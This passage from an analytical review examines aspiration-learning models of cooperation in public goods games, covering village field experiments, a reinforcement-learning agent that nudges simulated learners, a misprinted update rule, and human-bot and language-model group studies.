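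Both explanations are probably partly right. Payoff feedback speeds up the decline in contributions, which is hard to explain if everyone understands the game from the start. But simply repeating choices that paid well doesn't easily explain why people give more to humans than to computers, or why they keep their conditional contribution schedules after someone explains the incentives. A Bush-Mosteller learner could account for some of the conditional pattern in repeated play, but not for the schedules.

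### High and low paths in Honduran villages

Averages hide much variation. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, studied 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Participants played in anonymous groups of five that stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 12 lempiras per round, and the experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally, so every unit contributed returned 0.4 to the contributor, as in the four-player game.

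The average contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but after the third round the players had visibly separated into high and low contributors. In a statistical model with two hidden states, the average contribution was about 9 lempiras in the high state and 4 in the low one. The probability of staying in the same state from one round to the next was 97.4% for the high state and 99.1% for the low state. At these rates, about 79% of high players and 92% of low players would never leave their state over nine transitions.

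Aspiration learning produced this kind of split in Kulkarni and Brunswicker's simulations. Free riders earn more than contributors in the same group, so low contributions receive stronger reinforcement. That would make people on the low path less likely to leave it, as was the case in the villages.

A rough calculation by hand gives an idea of the settings required. A villager earns 1 − 0.6a + 1.6f as a share of the endowment. With A = 0.9, β = 0.4 and X = 0.4, the earlier approximation puts the tipping point for a group of five at about p = 0.38. The villagers' first contributions averaged about 0.59 of the endowment, so contributions would rise in most groups, and the average would rise instead of falling. With X = 0.5, the tipping point is about 0.57, close to where the villagers began, so contributions would rise in some groups and fall in others. Papamichalis and colleagues calibrated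 an imitation model, not an aspiration model. It predicted a 35% chance that a low contributor in the first round would be a high contributor in the last, but the actual figure was 18%.

Several of their results are weaker evidence for a tipping point than they seem. On average, players who gave more than 5.75 lempiras gave less in the next round, and those who gave less than that gave more. At a real tipping point, high contributors would give more and low contributors would give less. Contributions would converge on 5.75 if players varied randomly around two stable levels, because an unusually high or low contribution tends to be followed by a more typical one.

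Villages were also more likely than not to finish high if at least 60% of their players started above 5.75. But players did not see contributions in other groups, so a village-wide share cannot itself be the point at which a group tips. Most of the remaining variation was between individuals. Some people may have been generous from the start, and players with more friends in the village gave slightly more.

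The effect of other players is also uncertain. When the others' average contribution in the previous round was one lempira higher, a player gives almost one lempira more by one estimate and almost nothing more by another. The larger estimate uses the others' contributions from two rounds ago to predict those of the previous round, which is valid only if the older contributions affect the player in no other way. For aspiration learners they would, because the payoff from two rounds ago has already changed the player's propensity to contribute. If people learn by the Bush-Mosteller rule, the larger estimate of their response to the previous round is too high.

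### Inferring intentions from repeated play

Hausladen and colleagues looked for types of player in 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people from earlier experiments. They first grouped players whose contributions followed a similar course, even if the changes came in different rounds. Someone who suddenly stops contributing in round 3 can therefore count as the same type as someone who does so in round 7. They then applied inverse Q-learning, which infers from people's decisions the rewards they seem to have been pursuing. Their version lets each player switch between two hidden intentions, one cooperative and one not.

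In the ten-round games, this gave six groups. Some people free rode throughout and others contributed throughout, including a group that kept giving when their partners did not. Some gave nearly everything and then abruptly stopped for good. Others gradually gave less, and their complete free riding came mostly near the end. The most novel type was the "Switchers", who changed intention in nearly half of all rounds and made up 21.4% of players across all game lengths. The types overlap, since about 27% of players resembled another group more than their own.

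The table shows how an aspiration learner might produce each pattern in the four-player game. These explanations follow from the learning rule, not from fitting it to data.

| Pattern | How an aspiration learner could produce it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting free riding | A of 1 or less, so that free riding always satisfies | None |
| High contributions in a generous group | Most A below 1.6 | None |
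| High contributions in a stingy group | A below the payoff from being exploited | Requires a very low A |
| Sudden, permanent stop | A between 0.4 and 1 with high β, as in GRIM | Impossible if every outcome satisfies |
| Frequent switching | A high enough to disappoint in most rounds | Very high β would give regular alternation |
| Collapse near the end | None | Requires looking ahead |

The model easily reproduces the sudden stop with an ordinary aspiration level. With A = 0.9, β = 3 and X = 0.4, a player at p = 0.95 who gives 0.9 while the others average 0.1 earns 0.58, and the propensity drops to about 0.24 in one round. Small contributions then satisfy the player and lower the propensity further. At the aspiration level that Horita and colleagues fitted, the same experience would raise the propensity. If some students were like this player, fitting one set of parameters to everyone could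 easily have hidden them.

Hausladen and colleagues compare the players who suddenly stop to GRIM, to win-stay, lose-shift (another name for Pavlov) and to models with adaptive aspirations. They did not fit any aspiration model, but suggest adding aspirations in future work. So neither their study nor the Honduran one tests the Bush-Mosteller rule.

A better test would estimate a separate aspiration level for each person, or at least for each type of player, and compare the rule with a pure habit model. It would also use players who see only their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin have collected such data from 40 groups and made them public, though their analysis compares rates of decline and does not fit a learning rule. Nine rounds per person are few for estimating several parameters, so estimating by type would be more practical than estimating by individual.

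## A trained agent playing with three aspiration learners

When four learners with A = 1, X = 0.4 and β = 0.4 play together, their contributions tend to drift up or down, more often down. Kulkarni and Brunswicker asked whether one player could make contributions rise in more groups. They replaced one learner with an agent that uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a whole game. The agent can affect the other three players only through what it puts into the pool, because it can't send messages, punish anyone or change the rules.

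### Training and results

Each game lasts 25 rounds, and the agent chooses its contribution in steps of 0.01. Kulkarni and Brunswicker trained two versions. In the first, the reward for each round is the sum of the three learners' contributions. In the second, it depends on how many of the three gave more than 0.5. Neither reward includes the agent's own payoff, so contributing does not directly reduce the agent's reward.

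Training ran for 4 million steps with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how much the agent's behaviour changes in one update. At one point the article equates a step with a game, but a step is usually a single round, which would mean the agent trained on 160,000 games. Each trained agent then played 10,000 games with three learners, for comparison with 10,000 games among four learners.

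| Measure | Four learners | Agent rewarded for total contributions | Agent rewarded for contributions above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total contributions per game | 36.995 | 40.035 (+8.22%) | 40.268 (+8.85%) |
| Share of contributions above 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.552 (+12.42%) | 0.56 (+14.87%) |

The last percentage is correct if the unrounded share was 0.564, though it looks too high for a share of 0.56. The two agents did not differ significantly.

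The totals almost certainly exclude the agent's own contributions, since the accompanying graphs track only three learners. If so, the learners contribute an average of 0.53 or 0.54 with an agent, compared with about 0.49 in the baseline. The learners themselves therefore contribute more, but only by about 0.04 each per round. With 10,000 games per condition, even this small difference is far larger than chance would produce.

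Leaving out the agent's contributions also hides how much it loses by making them. Both agents gave a lot in roughly the first seven rounds and less afterwards, though still more than a learner in the baseline games. Suppose an agent gave everything for seven rounds, where a learner would have given half, and then gave no more than a learner would. It would contribute 3.5 extra units and lose 0.6 on each, or 2.1 in total. The learners' extra 3 units would return only about 1.2 to it, so a player who cared about its own earnings would not copy this strategy.

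Kulkarni and Brunswicker did not test an agent that contributes everything in every round, so it is unclear how much of the gain required training.

### Paying contributors and free riders alike

Each unit the agent contributes adds 0.4 to every learner's payoff, so a full contribution affects learning exactly as if each learner's aspiration level were 0.4 lower for that round. If the agent contributes its full unit, any learner who contributed two thirds of a unit or less is satisfied, whatever the other two learners did. If the agent contributes nothing, a learner who contributed two thirds is satisfied only if the other two learners contributed at least one unit between them.

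But the pool pays everyone equally, so the same contribution also rewards learners who are free riding. For example, suppose the other two learners give 0.3 each and all learners follow the original 2016 rule. For a learner with p = 0.6 who gives 0.7, p falls to 0.56 if the agent gives nothing and rises to 0.64 if it gives everything. For a learner with p = 0.3 who gives 0.1, p falls to 0.28 if the agent gives nothing and to 0.23 if it gives everything. The agent's generosity encourages the first learner to contribute and the second to keep free riding.

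Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe this influence as a social norm, which the agent's early generosity establishes and the learners maintain by contributing when they see others contribute. But the learners in the model observe only their own payoffs. If an experimenter added 0.4 to every learner's payoff, the learners would respond exactly as they do to a full contribution by the agent, so the simulation tests the effect of a subsidy paid through the pool.

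### The swapped factors

The printed rule for contributions below X swaps p and 1 − p, which can push a propensity below 0. For example, with p = 0.2 and s = 0.4, a satisfied low contributor's propensity becomes −0.12 instead of 0.12.

A stimulus of 0.4 is rare in this game, but much smaller ones can push p below zero when p is already low. If a learner with p = 0.1 gives nothing, its p becomes negative when the other three players contribute more than about 0.23 on average, and the agent alone can raise that average to 0.33. Once p is negative, part of the printed rule also has the opposite of its intended effect. A disappointed low contributor should become more inclined to give, but with p = −0.12 and s = −0.05 the printed rule lowers p further, to about −0.13.

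The article does not show whether the swap is a misprint. The web version of Kulkarni and Brunswicker's article contains the same equations as the PDF, so conversion did not cause the swap. The submission record lists a single version, from September 2024, and no correction. The code might settle the question, but Kulkarni and Brunswicker offer it only on request. Their learners reproduce the conditional pattern that Ezaki and colleagues found, but this does not show which rule they used, because low contributors tend to keep giving little under either rule.

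The swap affects what the agent should learn to do. The table shows the expected change in p over one round when all three learners have the same p. The figures are hand calculations using the earlier approximation for groups with equal propensities.

| Learners' p | Original rule, agent gives 0 | Original rule, agent gives 1 | Printed rule, agent gives 0 | Printed rule, agent gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
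| 0.2 | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.024 | −0.106 |
| 0.3 | −0.012 | −0.010 | −0.026 | −0.065 |
| 0.4 | −0.014 | +0.004 | −0.021 | −0.018 |
| 0.5 | −0.008 | +0.023 | −0.008 | +0.023 |
| 0.7 | +0.006 | +0.042 | +0.010 | +0.051 |

Under the original rule, a full contribution helps learners in the middle of the range and above and makes almost no difference to those who give little, so an agent that always gave everything would do about as well as one that chose when to give. Under the printed rule, a full contribution still helps at 0.5 and above, but at 0.2 it speeds up the decline more than fourfold. The agent should then give generously at first and stop giving to groups whose contributions have started to fall.

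That could explain why the agents gave less after about seven rounds. Kulkarni and Brunswicker suggest that the learners had taken over the norm by then, which allowed the agent to cut back. But the agent gains nothing by cutting back, because its reward does not count what it spends. If the simulations used the printed rule, the agent would have a reason to withhold contributions when a group's giving was falling, which would lower its average over all games. Alternatively, its choices may hardly matter once a group has settled, so that training gave it little reason to choose any particular amount. Separate averages for groups with rising and falling contributions would help to tell these explanations apart, but the article reports only the agent's average contribution over all games.

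Running the baseline under both rules and comparing the totals with 36.995 would be a simple check on the code. The check would also require trying different ways of handling draws below 0 or above 1, because the article does not specify one.

Even if the swap is only a misprint, the results cover a single combination of A, X and β. It puts the tipping point close to the average first contribution of 0.5, where a small push has the largest effect. According to the earlier approximation for A = 0.9, groups with X = 0.1 reach high contributions from any starting point, so an agent would have little to add. All the learners also have the same parameters, and Kulkarni and Brunswicker list the lack of free riders and unconditional cooperators as a limitation.

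### One generous player among three people

The simulation had no human players. The closest later test with people is *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), which cites Kulkarni and Brunswicker. Its 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens per round, and the multiplier was 1.5. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Half the groups were told the bot was an AI, and half were told it was a person. After each round, participants saw their own payoff and the group's total contribution.

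The bot's strategy made no significant difference to people's contributions. Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 whichever bot the group had. In a regression, people with the free-riding bot gave 1.1 tokens more than people with the fully generous one (95% CI −4.5 to 6.7). But the regression controls for what the others gave in the previous round, which is how a bot's contributions would affect people, so the similar averages are better evidence than the regression.

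The simulated learners would have reacted much more strongly. If all three participants followed the original rule with A = 1, X = 0.4 and β = 0.4, and started at p = 0.45, then by the same approximation those with the generous bot would be giving about 25 tokens more by round ten than those with the free-riding bot. Mutzner and colleagues had only about 26 groups for each kind of bot, so they could have missed a small effect, but probably not one that large.

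This counts more against these parameter values as a description of people than against aspiration learning in general. When Horita's team fitted the rule to students' behavior, the best-fitting aspiration level was below every possible payoff. Learners with such low aspirations are never disappointed, so a generous player cannot keep them contributing by turning disappointment into satisfaction.

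Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the other two people in the group and the use of group totals as feedback diluted the bot's influence. Showing each player's contribution could make a generous example easier to notice, but it would make no difference to a Bush-Mosteller learner. An experiment that compared the two kinds of feedback could therefore separate the effect of a norm from that of a subsidy.

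### Unconditional and conditional generosity

In models without aspirations, adding a player who gives regardless of what others do seems to be a poor way to promote cooperation. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated populations in which higher-earning strategies spread. Agents that always cooperated did not make the other players more cooperative. They raised everyone's payoff by the same amount, so free riders kept their advantage.

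Agents that copied the player they were grouped with did help. If a share ρ of a player's k co-players are such agents, cooperating earns the player at least as much as defecting when the multiplier is at least (k + 1)/(ρk + 1). In a group of four with one copying agent, k = 3 and ρ = 1/3, so the multiplier has to be at least 2. With a multiplier of 1.6, half of the co-players would have to be copying agents. The formula assumes that an agent's choice matches the player's in the same round, but a real agent could do this only by predicting the player's choice.

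An aspiration learner doesn't compare contributing with free riding, so a gift that leaves free riders earning more can still keep a contributor satisfied. So unconditional giving can work on aspiration learners where Hintze and Adami found that it failed.

Rewarding only cooperators is easier on a network, where an agent can treat each neighbour differently. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) analysed players who copy successful neighbours, with agents placed at random among them. For a large network where everyone has three neighbours and the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, their formula gives a minimum share of agents of 25% if the agents reward only cooperators and 50% if they reward nobody. Agents that reward nobody can still help by reducing contact between cooperators and defectors. In the paper's simulations,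 cooperation peaked at an intermediate share of agents, since too many keep cooperators from clustering.

People can also respond poorly to unconditional generosity. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants played in pairs with a new partner each round, exchanged messages, and knew whether the partner was a person or a machine. They cooperated about as much with agents that acted fairly as with other people, but less with agents that nearly always cooperated.

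Groups of language models responded more to a generous example. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, had ten agents play a ten-round public goods game with a multiplier of 3. In the baseline, the share of their wealth that agents gave fell by about 3 percentage points per round. With one agent programmed to give everything, the others' contributions stayed almost level, and with two they rose by about 1 point per round. But when the generous agents were present, the language models gave less relative to what they expected from others. In a final one-round game with strangers, having played with a generous agent made no significant difference.

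The language models in that last test apparently adjusted to the group they were in, but a Bush-Mosteller learner would carry its propensity into a new group. If a generous agent had raised that propensity to p = 0.9, the learner would go on to give most of its money to strangers.

Other researchers have used messages to encourage cooperation. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), a few language-model agents that were trained to cooperate spread cooperation through a team by sharing their arguments. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants to 1,283 people in small groups that had to reach a common target. Messages favouring cooperation raised contributions, but only for the first few rounds. Messages that excused selfishness had a larger and considerably longer-lasting effect.
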